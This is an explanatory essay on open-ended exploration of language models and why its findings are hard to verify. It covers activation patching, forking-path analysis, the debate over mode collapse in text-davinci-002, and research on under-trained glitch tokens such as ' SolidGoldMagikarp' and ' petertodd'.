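# Open-ended exploration of pretrained language models: how it is done and why its findings are hard to verify

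## What it means to explore a language model without a hypothesis

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing (pretraining), then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training). A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Nobody writes the rules a model uses to compute its probabilities. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the predictions are good. Anyone who wants to know what those numbers do has to study the model much as a biologist studies an organism.

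Research on language models, called interpretability when it concerns their internals, sometimes tests definite predictions. Much of it starts before there is a claim to test. A curious researcher types in odd prompts, plots internal numbers and follows up whatever looks strange. But a model contains so many numbers, and there are so many ways to look at them, that striking patterns turn up whether or not they mean anything.

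### From text to probabilities

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is tiny by present standards and anyone can download it. Its input might be "The capital of France is".

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The example becomes five tokens, one per word, with each space included in the word after it. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers learned during training, and adds a second vector that represents the token's position. The computation therefore starts with five vectors, one per token.

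Each of these vectors is the start of a residual stream, the running vector at one token position to which every layer adds something. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with two blocks apiece. The attention block computes, for each position, a weighted mixture of information from that position and the earlier ones. The other block, a small network known as an MLP, works on each position separately: it turns the 768 numbers into 3,072 intermediate values (neurons), applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and turns the result back into 768 numbers. Neither block overwrites the stream. With x for the vector at one position, a layer does this:

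x ← x + Attention(LN(x)), and then x ← x + MLP(LN(x))

LN is layer normalisation. Before a block receives its input, the model subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by constants learned in training. Many newer models leave out the subtraction. The block's input therefore depends on the vector's direction and hardly at all on its length. If one stream is ten times another, the next block receives practically the same input from both, though the two look very different in a plot of raw values.

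After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. For the word after "is", only the vector at "is" counts. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary

To write text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Before computing the probabilities, it can divide the logits by a number called the temperature. If the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for the next most likely token, "Paris" is about 7.4 times as likely as that token at temperature 1, 55 times at 0.5 and 2.7 times at 2. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token.

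### Reading and changing a model's internals

Most companies offer their strongest models only through an API that accepts text and returns text, at best with the probabilities of a few top tokens. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. They can then record any activation (a number or vector that the model computes for a given input) at any layer and token. They can also repeat a run, or change a value partway through and let the rest of the computation proceed.

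That last possibility is an intervention. A researcher runs GPT-2 on "The capital of Italy is" and stores the residual-stream vector at "Italy" after layer 5. The researcher then runs the sentence about France, replaces the vector at "France" after layer 5 with the stored one, and lets the remaining layers run. If the top prediction changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the information at that position and layer was enough to change the answer. A swap before the first layer is equivalent to typing the other country, so the answer must change, while a swap after the last layer has no effect because the prediction comes from the vector at "is". Attention carries the country to the final position somewhere between these two points, and finding out where takes an experiment. Swapping the vectors at "capital" is a way to check the code. Attention in GPT-2 doesn't draw on later positions, so those vectors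 are identical in both runs and swapping them must have no effect.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence for claims about a model's internals on a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. If the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer produces it, since an earlier layer could encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations makes refusals more frequent, the researcher can add that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions of the test. It remains unknown whether this is *the* mechanism, or whether the intervention works on new prompts. Claims on the top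 rung are about what would have happened on one particular prompt if an activation had been different, and they require assumptions about what else stays fixed.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues labelled 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely, without implying causation. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the vocabulary of a young field and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

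### An exploratory session

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than twenty papers, divides research into stages in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). Exploration follows the choice of a problem. It may begin from a question as loose as "what changes in an LLM during chat fine-tuning?" and aims only to gain information. The understanding stage begins once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would count for or against it. Nanda's example is whether chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the special token that marks the end of a turn. Distillation then reduces the findings to a few claims and requires enough evidence to convince a sceptical outsider, which is more than researchers need to convince themselves. Researchers move back and forth between these stages. Nanda thinks newcomers often get stuck because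 they believe they should already have a hypothesis while they are still exploring.

A researcher might start by picking a model small enough to answer in seconds, because Nanda's main advice for this stage is to keep the time between idea and result short. They collect 1,000 short prompts from an online forum, sample a few continuations of each and read them. Then they run the prompts again and record the residual stream. At 50 tokens per prompt, GPT-2 small yields 650,000 vectors, counting the embeddings and the output of each layer, or about half a billion numbers. That is too many to look at, so the researcher keeps one layer, averages its vectors over the tokens of each prompt, sorts the prompts by one coordinate after another and reads those with the highest and lowest values.

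Suppose that one coordinate is high for nearly every prompt that ends in a question mark. The researcher notes this in the running document of highlights that Nanda recommends, then replaces the question marks with full stops and changes nothing else. The coordinate stays high. Looking at the sorted list again, the researcher sees that the questions were also much shorter than the other prompts. When the researcher cuts the long prompts to the same length, the coordinate goes up for those as well. The coordinate was tracking text length rather than questions. Finding this out took three plots and perhaps ten minutes, but a busier researcher might have stopped after the first plot and kept the wrong interpretation.

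### Exploratory and confirmatory research

That first plot was reasonable to make, but it would have been a poor result to publish because it was exploratory, not confirmatory. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these two kinds of research. Confirmatory research tests an existing hypothesis with a design fixed in advance. Exploratory research gathers information about something poorly understood, looks for patterns and formulates hypotheses for later work. The paper argues that most empirical work in machine learning passes for confirmatory when it is exploratory.

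Herrmann and colleagues are mainly referring to the standard paper that introduces a new method and shows it beating older ones on a set of benchmarks. Such a comparison is less of a test than it appears, because the people running it pick the datasets, know their own method far better than its competitors, and are under pressure to publish a win. Herrmann and colleagues cite a neutral study of methods for predicting survival times, in which almost any method could reach almost any rank depending on the choice of datasets, performance measure and way of averaging. They also list reported advances that later researchers could not reproduce. For example, a systematic review of clinical prediction found no benefit of machine learning over logistic regression, a much older statistical technique. They say nobody knows how much published work has this problem, so the "most" in their thesis is a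 judgement.

Their remedy includes more exploratory research, labeled as such. They want conferences to accept experiments whose only purpose is insight, and they also want neutral comparisons and replications. They treat exploration and hypothesis testing as ends of a scale, because in a young field even a careful test leaves it unclear how far the result generalizes.

Interpretability research has drawn a similar complaint. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses Leavitt and Morcos's argument that attention heatmaps and pictures of what a component responds to often aid intuition without yielding a claim that an experiment could refute. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers declare in advance which analyses test a hypothesis and which generate one. They must also disclose how many versions of a prompt they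 tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the final hypothesis. These disclosures are needed because running another variant of such an experiment costs almost nothing, so researchers can try many before reporting one.

### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* how a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem as one who runs many. A researcher may choose one of several tests before seeing the data, or run all of them and report the best, which people call fishing. A more innocent practice falls between these two. The researcher runs one test but settles its details after looking at the data, so different data would have led to a different and equally sensible test. Gelman and Loken write a test with choices fixed in advance as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the choices of analysis, and a test on a forking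 path as T(y; φ(y)), because the choices depend on the data. Researchers accused of taking a forking path tend to think they are being accused of fishing, which they truthfully deny.

Their invented example is a mathematics test that Democrats and Republicans take in two wordings, one about health care and one about the military. The hypothesis is that context matters. An effect found only among men would fit this hypothesis, since men may be more ideological, but so would an effect found only among women, since women may be more sensitive to context. They also discuss a published study of men's arm size and views on redistributing wealth. The effect in that study reached statistical significance only after the researchers removed two questionnaire items they had found unreliable in the American sample. Even when each such decision is defensible, the reported significance level is misleading.

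The session with the question marks involved many choices that could have gone differently: the forum, the layer, the averaging, the decision to sort by coordinates. Had nothing stood out in one layer, there were eleven others to try. Gelman and Loken add that such choices matter less when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Estimating how many patterns would appear by chance alone takes arithmetic and comparison systems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title recalls a brain scan that found "activity" in a dead fish, raises the worry about chance patterns for AI. People who study language models can check their findings more easily than psychologists can. They can fix the layer, the coordinate and the cut-off, write a thousand new prompts, and rerun the analysis in an afternoon. But a rerun cannot correct for a narrow choice of model or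 prompt type that both rounds share.

### How a finding can escape refutation

A rerun also needs a claim that could fail it, and there are three quite different ways for a finding not to have one.

A hypothesis can be too vague to predict anything. Gelman and Loken discuss experiments on extrasensory perception that the psychologist Daryl Bem published in 2011. Students guessed the future position of erotic pictures better than chance but did no better than chance with other pictures. Bem and two colleagues replied to critics that the hypothesis about erotic pictures had come before the data, and Gelman and Loken see no reason to doubt this. They object that guesses *worse* than chance would have fit the theory equally well, since arousal might interfere with precognition. The claim "This layer deals with abstract ideas" is just as vague until somebody says which inputs should activate the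 layer and which should not.

A claim can also start out definite and lose its content through revision. Suppose researchers propose that a component carries out a task. They find that it matters for only some inputs, so they call it a contributor. Then the claim fails on a second model, so they call it one strategy among several. Each revision may be right, but it produces a new claim that needs a new test. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, guards against this by setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. A claim that misses its threshold has failed, and researchers can't quietly restate it in a weaker form. The paper credits three of its most useful results to such failures. One was the discovery that, near the end of training, a popular shortcut for estimating the effects of interventions ran opposite to the measured effects.

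A claim may also be definite and stable but non-identifiable, meaning that the available measurements fit rival claims just as well. For example, a layer's activations might predict refusal because that layer produces refusal, or because an earlier layer drives both the activations and the refusal. More prompts of the same sort will not distinguish these explanations. The researcher needs a different kind of measurement, which sometimes requires access they do not have.

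### Mode collapse and its wrong cause

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher Janus, then at the AI company Conjecture, reported that text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer each time it was asked "are bugs real?". The model, a closed one that OpenAI offered through its API, repeatedly replied that there is no one answer. It did so even at temperature 1, and often assigned the next token a probability above 99%. An older base model, davinci, gave varied replies. Janus called this mode collapse, after a common fault in an earlier kind of generative network.

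Janus first guessed that post-training had taught the model a stock reply to controversial questions. But the sameness also appeared in a story about a lawyer hired by a Google chatbot, written in the clipped style of the forum 4chan. The narrator kept leaving just as the story got going. Few training examples can have resembled this story. Janus then asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a tall peak at 97. People are bad at picking random numbers, and the model might have been imitating a person, so Janus changed the prompt to report the roll of a fair die. The distribution stayed lopsided and flattened only when the prompt looked like a Python interpreter session.

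Janus also tested whether the model was just behaving as if it were sampled at a lower temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it became more varied. When Janus overwrote some words in the middle of an answer and let the model continue, the text usually returned to the same conclusion, once word for word.

The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF", but OpenAI had not used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on text-davinci-002. In RLHF, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The explanation was attractive because pretraining rewards a model for matching the variety of real text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores best. Janus added a correction after several credible sources pointed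 out the error, and explained in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that the mistake had lasted because months of conversations with dozens of people, none of whom objected, had come to feel like confirmation. A commenter soon reported that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the model had been trained by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce human demonstrations and model outputs that human raters had scored seven out of seven. OpenAI did use RLHF on its successor, text-davinci-003.

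The observations of text-davinci-002 still held, since none of them depended on how OpenAI had trained it. As a fallback explanation, a commenter suggested that RLHF models may have written the highly rated samples, and that text-davinci-002 may have picked up their habits through fine-tuning. Jan Leike of OpenAI had said that the samples came from a mix of earlier models, with very few, if any, from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models, so outsiders could not check the commenter's suggestion.

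Researchers at Conjecture then compared the models' entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023). The peak at 97 was absent from text-davinci-003. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. They also gave the lawyer story to davinci at temperature 0.3, and somebody left in six of ten completions there too, so the story had been weaker evidence of a change in post-training than it seemed. They suggested that RLHF might even protect variety, because it normally includes a penalty, absent from ordinary fine-tuning, for drifting from the base model.

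Conjecture's researchers used only four prompts and said they were not fully sure of their conclusion. They noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published after they wrote theirs, showed that RLHF made that model's probabilities less reliable. One commenter objected to measuring entropy over the next token. Janus had passed on an anecdote about an OpenAI model that was trained too hard to sound positive and ended every story with a wedding party. Such a model could have plenty of freedom in choosing each word while its stories all led to the same ending, and next-token entropy would miss this. In the commenter's experience with poems, text-davinci-003 was much the more monotonous of the two models. The ranking of the models therefore depends on whether one measures tokens or whole texts, which is the kind of forking path Gelman and Loken describe.

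Papers from 2025 and 2026 propose several causes of mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) attributes it to the people who rate answers. The paper models the reward as true quality plus α times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the base model, so a positive α means that raters prefer typical text. It estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model, from 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness. Training against such a reward raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one, which acts like a lower temperature among equally good answers. This would make the random number that was already most likely under the base model even more likely. That fits poorly with Janus's observation that the rankings of davinci and text-davinci-002 seemed unrelated, but davinci was the wrong comparison because text-davinci-002 descended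 from another base model, code-davinci-002. *Verbalized Sampling* still cites Janus's 2022 post for the statement that methods like RLHF can cause mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the expected score is enough to cause collapse, even when several answers are valid.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined each stage of post-training separately, which nobody could do with OpenAI's models. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released the model as it stood after every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" line was trained on long reasoning texts generated by two other models, the "Instruct" line was trained on a broader mixture of sources,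 and "RL-Zero" was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Training on preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

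Reinforcement learning reduced diversity the least here, though it mostly used rewards that a program can check, such as correct answers in mathematics, and so was not RLHF. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine where diversity is lost. But they compared existing models and did not retrain one on altered data, and the Instruct line itself started from the fine-tuned Think model. Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. On one programming benchmark, more than nine-tenths of the decline came from the disappearance of wrong solutions, and the rest was narrowing among correct ones. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the decline was real narrowing.

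Supervised fine-tuning does not always make a model's answers less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt matched, and divided this by the same figure for people. Before fine-tuning, three of their four models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on survey questions, meaning their answers varied less than people's. On programming problems, where the study scored similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than people and others less. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from either direction.

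Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) provide the most direct evidence of what causes narrowing in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, because they trained the models themselves. Using questions on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, they trained separate copies of each model towards either end and varied the strength of the training pressure. The favoured view came to dominate under supervised fine-tuning, direct training on preference pairs and RLHF. With enough pressure, the models picked it even when the prompt told them to take the opposite side. Only one of the three models, Llama-3.1, was trained with RLHF. Because the training signal was deliberately one-sided, the experiment shows that such a signal is enough to cause narrowing with any of these methods, but it doesn't show how commercial models became narrow.

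This evidence suggests that the content of the training data matters more, and the name of the algorithm less, than Janus and many readers assumed in 2022. The source of the 97 is still unknown. The obvious test is to repeat the fine-tuning of text-davinci-002 without the samples from earlier models and see whether the peak disappears, but OpenAI has never published those samples and has since withdrawn the model.

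## Tokens that GPT models could not repeat

In January 2023, people reported outputs from OpenAI's models that were even stranger than the peak at 97. This time outsiders could look for the cause, because the investigation had started with the weights of an open model.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who were on the AI safety training programme SERI-MATS in London, wanted to generate prompts automatically. Their program searched for the input that made a given target word most probable. It adjusted embeddings in small steps while keeping them close to those of real tokens. The researchers believed this worked because tokens with related meanings have nearby embeddings. They explored how embeddings were arranged in GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters and GPT-2's tokeniser, using k-means clustering. This sorts points into a chosen number of groups, each around its own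 average, or centroid.

Many of the groups made sense. But when Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to each centroid, they kept finding the same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The opening space is part of the token.) Usually, the string wasn't in the group whose centroid it was nearest to.

They first guessed, wrongly, that these strings had the shortest embeddings. They then guessed, correctly, that many of them were among the tokens closest to the average of all the embeddings. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the members of a group can all lie far from their centroid, each in a different direction, while the centroid is fairly close to the overall average. A token at the overall average is then the nearest one to many centroids, though it can belong to only one group. A commenter recognised the effect as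 hubness, which had once puzzled music retrieval researchers because one Joni Mitchell track kept turning up in their searches. Hubness explains why the clustering kept returning tokens near the average, but not why these particular strings were there.

### What the models answered

Rumbelow and Watkins found little when they searched the web for the strings, so they asked ChatGPT about them. It treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute" and repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". For most of the other strings, it stopped writing after the opening quotation mark.

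ChatGPT had no temperature control and kept changing, so they switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. They set the temperature to 0 and used twelve slightly different prompts to ask for each string to be repeated. The outputs included statements that the model couldn't hear, spellings of invented words, and insults ("You're a jerk", for "StreamerBot"). Sometimes the same prompt produced two different answers, which shouldn't happen at temperature 0. They guessed that when two tokens have almost equal logits, tiny rounding differences between runs determine which one is chosen.

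They then made the same kind of request for all 50,257 tokens. Text matching left a few thousand that the model had not clearly repeated, and a second round with ChatGPT reduced these to 374. Rumbelow and Watkins judged about 133 of them "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly word fragments, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". The two groups were not sharply separated, and Rumbelow and Watkins chose to pursue the tokens that made ChatGPT stall or hallucinate, or that made GPT-3 produce something insulting, sinister or bizarre.

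### A vocabulary built from different text

Developers build the tokeniser before they train the model. GPT-2's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible bytes as its vocabulary. It then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. After 50,000 merges, any string that was frequent enough in the sample has its own token, even if that token is useless elsewhere.

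A reader traced " SolidGoldMagikarp" and several other tokens to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, so their usernames were very common. Other tokens looked like scraps of game logs and shop websites. The sample used to build the vocabulary evidently included such pages. If OpenAI left most of them out of the text used to train the model, the vocabulary would contain entries that hardly ever appeared in that text.

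This explanation implies that untrained tokens should have short input embeddings in models trained with weight decay. A token's input embedding is used only when the token appears in the input. If the token never appears during training, prediction errors cannot change its embedding, which would stay at its initial value without weight decay. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes one part in 100,000, about 5% of the embedding's original length remains after 300,000 steps.

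That may be compatible with Rumbelow and Watkins's failed first guess, although the two seem to clash. In GPT-J, the average embedding is about 1.7 from the origin, and most token embeddings are about 1 from the average. If these two displacements are roughly at right angles, a typical embedding has a length of about 2.0. An untrained token's embedding at the average would then be shorter than most, but not the shortest. The argument doesn't explain why such embeddings should be at the average rather than near zero.

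The output side works differently. Write u(i) for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token i, and h for the model's final vector at some position. The logit is z(i) = u(i) · h. If the next word is some other token, a training step with learning rate η changes the row like this:

u(i) ← u(i) − η p(i) h

Training therefore pushes a token that never comes next away from h at every position in the training text, until the token's probability p(i) is close to zero. Since it pushes all unused tokens away from the same vectors, these tokens should end up pointing in a similar direction.

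GPT-J has separate input and output embeddings, but GPT-2 uses one matrix for both (tied embeddings). Training updates to the output embeddings therefore also change the input embeddings, so an unused token's embedding is no longer expected to be short. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the odd tokens tended to lie as far as possible from the average embedding. Anyone who expected them to lie near the average, as in GPT-J, would have mistaken this for a refutation. With tied embeddings, the sensible check is whether a token's embedding points in the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused.

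The explanation also applies to tokens that nobody had tried. Dull strings missing from the training text should fail as readily as eerie ones. A model whose tokeniser was built from other data should have more tokens it cannot repeat than one whose tokeniser was built from its own training data. And if a company changes its tokeniser, the old strings should stop causing failures, because the new tokeniser would split them into ordinary tokens. ChatGPT did stop failing on the known strings around 14 February 2023. Watkins at first took this for a patch, but later thought a switch to a new tokeniser was more likely.

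### Searching 24 models for untrained tokens

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned these consequences into an automatic search. Both worked at the AI company Cohere. They first set aside tokens that no input text can produce and tokens that hold only part of a character. They then ranked the rest by a number computed from the weights. For models with separate embeddings this was the length of the input embedding. For models with tied embeddings they averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused, giving a reference vector r, and computed each token's cosine distance from it:

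distance(i) = 1 − (u(i) · r) / (|u(i)| |r|)

A small distance means that token i points in nearly the same direction as the unused ones.

The ranking only produces candidates, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each model with three prompts that make repetition almost unavoidable. One prompt shows a device repeatedly copying its input and leaves the last copy for the model to fill in, where an ordinary token gets a high probability. They counted a candidate as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% at each of the first three generated positions on all three prompts.

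They confirmed some tokens in all 24 models they listed, typically 5–50% of the candidates, or 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The table shows nine of the models, and its last column gives confirmed tokens as a share of the vocabulary.

| Model | Tokeniser | Tested | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 999 | 103 | 0.20% |
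| GPT-NeoX 20B | built from its training data | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 2B | Google's | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | Google's | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX both trained on the Pile, a public dataset, but only GPT-NeoX had a tokeniser built from it. GPT-NeoX had 10 confirmed tokens, while GPT-J had 200. OLMo used GPT-NeoX's tokeniser but trained on other data, and it had 178. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but the counts are consistent with the explanation. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The gap between the two Gemma models, which share a vocabulary, shows that the tokeniser isn't the only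 factor.

The most direct evidence comes from OLMo, whose developers supplied token counts from the training data. The measures computed from the weights tracked how often each token had appeared, from the rarest to the most common, across ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompting test on nearly the whole OLMo vocabulary. Of the 49,575 tokens tested, 191 failed, and 175 of those were in the top 2% by embedding length. (The count ranges from 175 to 179, depending on the measure.) Testing only that 2% would therefore have found about 92% of the failures. The explanation would have been in doubt if common tokens had been among those with the shortest embeddings, or if the model had repeated the tokens with the shortest embeddings normally.

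The training data for the tokeniser of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, are public, so Land and Bartolo could trace bad tokens to single files. One file repeated a mangled "lorem ipsum" string to show how long a Java variable name can be. Another listed Wordle solutions by dialect and produced a token for a variety of Swiss German.

A marker that appears only in inputs fails the repetition test even if it appeared constantly in training. Some other tokens pass the test but still cause trouble in ordinary use, because the 1% threshold is strict. Nobody in this work retrained a model with and without a given token. With less compute, anyone with an open-weight model could add a new entry to its vocabulary, leave that entry untrained, and ask the model to repeat it.

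Researchers can only prompt closed models, so they find candidate tokens in open models that share the same tokeniser. Land and Bartolo asked chat models to reformat a list of "passwords" without altering them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to repeat many strings that were under-trained in open models with the same vocabulary, such as " ForCanBeConverted". GPT-4o has a different tokeniser and failed on different strings, some apparently taken from Chinese advertisements.

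At least one username from the old list still caused errors in GPT-4, which has a different vocabulary. Simon Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023) relays the finding that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The token probably comes from davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts on r/counting. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes an exploration of two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. The models were again simply asked to repeat strings, and they variously took " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. *Glitch Tokens*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, also lists a near-complete catalogue of such tokens and a post on fragments that byte-pair encoding leaves behind. A fragment like " TheNitrome" becomes a token as a step towards "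 TheNitromeFan" and is then almost never used alone. The tokeniser numbers its entries in the order it creates them, so a token whose number is close to that of a longer string containing it may be one of these fragments, and this can be noticed without inspecting the model's weights.

### " petertodd" as a character

Under-training explains why a token disrupts a model's output, but it explains much less about what the model then produces, which was what interested Watkins. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) recounts that every earlier request had been polite, so Watkins, on a whim, added "immediately!" to one that happened to be testing the token " petertodd". The model spelled out, in hyphenated capitals, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. The ruder wording produced nothing noteworthy with any other glitch token, so Watkins concentrated on this one. According to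 *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (Watkins and Rumbelow, 2023), the name almost certainly belongs to a Bitcoin developer, though nobody knows how it became a token.

Thousands of completions followed, many about tyrants, demons and the end of the world. When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta which Bible character was most closely related to " petertodd", 75 of 250 answers were Satan, and 37 more were the Devil, Lucifer or the Antichrist. When he asked about *Doctor Who* characters, 151 answers were the Master, the hero's arch-enemy. The later model text-davinci-003 tended to write about something else. Of the 2,000 poems it produced when asked for one about " petertodd", 52% mentioned " Leilan", a glitch token that comes from a character in the mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons*. Asked about " Leilan" directly, the models described a moon goddess or a great mother. Watkins came to see the two tokens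 as a pair, with " petertodd" as a universal antagonist.

Watkins argued that machine learning theory might explain why the token caused erratic behaviour, but could never fully explain why it caused this particular behaviour. The argument has some support, because some of the associations held up against controls. Text-davinci-003 mentioned AI or algorithms in almost 60% of completions when asked what would happen if " petertodd" steered human civilisation. The rate was about 4% for both the made-up name "petertogg" and the glitch token " gmaxwell", the username of another Bitcoin developer. Almost a quarter of the " petertodd" completions named Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics, and none of the control completions did.

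Those figures show that the outputs were not random, but they don't establish that the token evoked a persona or an archetype. The model may have seen the name a few times, perhaps in heated arguments about Bitcoin, and picked up the tone. Or it may often cast unfamiliar tokens as villains when a prompt is about stories. Asking the same questions about dozens of other under-trained tokens would help distinguish this second explanation from an archetype. If the model identified them as Satan and the Master about as often, the result would not be specific to " petertodd". Watkins recorded controls with random tokens for some prompts, but printed the lists of characters without matching counts for control tokens.

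A different character in a different model could also have counted against the reading, and text-davinci-003 produced one. Its Bible character was the priest Melchizedek, its *Star Wars* character was the robot C-3PO, and its archetype was the hero. Watkins attributed this to RLHF, which in a loose sense had trained the antagonism out of the token. That may be right, but if villain and hero both fit, the reading has the same weakness as the theory of precognition that Gelman and Loken discuss. Watkins did correct narrower claims in the same post. For example, it had said that other glitch tokens never turned into " petertodd", and Watkins added a counterexample a few months later.

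By January 2024 Watkins had also begun asking GPT-J to define points between tokens. He now had a more specific hypothesis, though he admitted it was vague. GPT-3 might have learned directions in its embedding space for a trickster or shadow figure and for a mother goddess, and the two under-trained tokens might happen to lie along those directions. One could test this by computing a direction from pairs such as "villain" and "hero", checking whether " petertodd" points along it more than other under-trained tokens do, and then moving a neutral token the same way to see whether stories prompted with it became darker. But OpenAI never released GPT-3's embeddings, and it withdrew the models that month. Some prompts had already stopped giving their original answers, for reasons outsiders could only guess at.

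*Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* (Watkins, 2024) tested the tokens " petertodd" and " Leilan" in those two models, which share GPT-3's vocabulary. The main prompts asked what "the archetypes" represented, one at a time or as a pair, with 250 completions per prompt. Three chatbots then summarized the themes. They described " petertodd" as chiefly a ruler in GPT-2 small, an everyman and occasional villain in GPT-2 XL, and a technical expert or authority figure in GPT-J. The chatbots still agreed that the tokens formed a duality of masculine and feminine. However, the prompts had supplied the archetypes and the pairing, and there were no control tokens to show whether any two odd names would have produced the same result. One chatbot noted that its data were mainly about " Leilan" and inferred what " petertodd" might stand for by taking the opposite. Requests for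 plain word lists produced more of the hostile associations, along with words linked to Bitcoin.

The two lines of work began in the same weeks, with the same tokens and equally casual prompts, but under-training is a claim about how often a token occurred in the training text. That count is known for OLMo, and anyone can look for its effects in the weights of dozens of other models. Watkins never specified how villainous the outputs had to be or which tokens should lack a persona, and the only models with the original behaviour are no longer available. A fair test on GPT-J would still be possible, but it would need fifty under-trained tokens, prompts that don't mention archetypes, readers who can't see which token produced which story, and a margin fixed beforehand by which " petertodd" has to stand out.

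## Definitions of empty points in GPT-J's embedding space

GPT-J has embeddings for 50,257 tokens, but it will run on any vector of 4,096 numbers substituted for an embedding. In *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), Watkins asked the model to define vectors that belong to no token.

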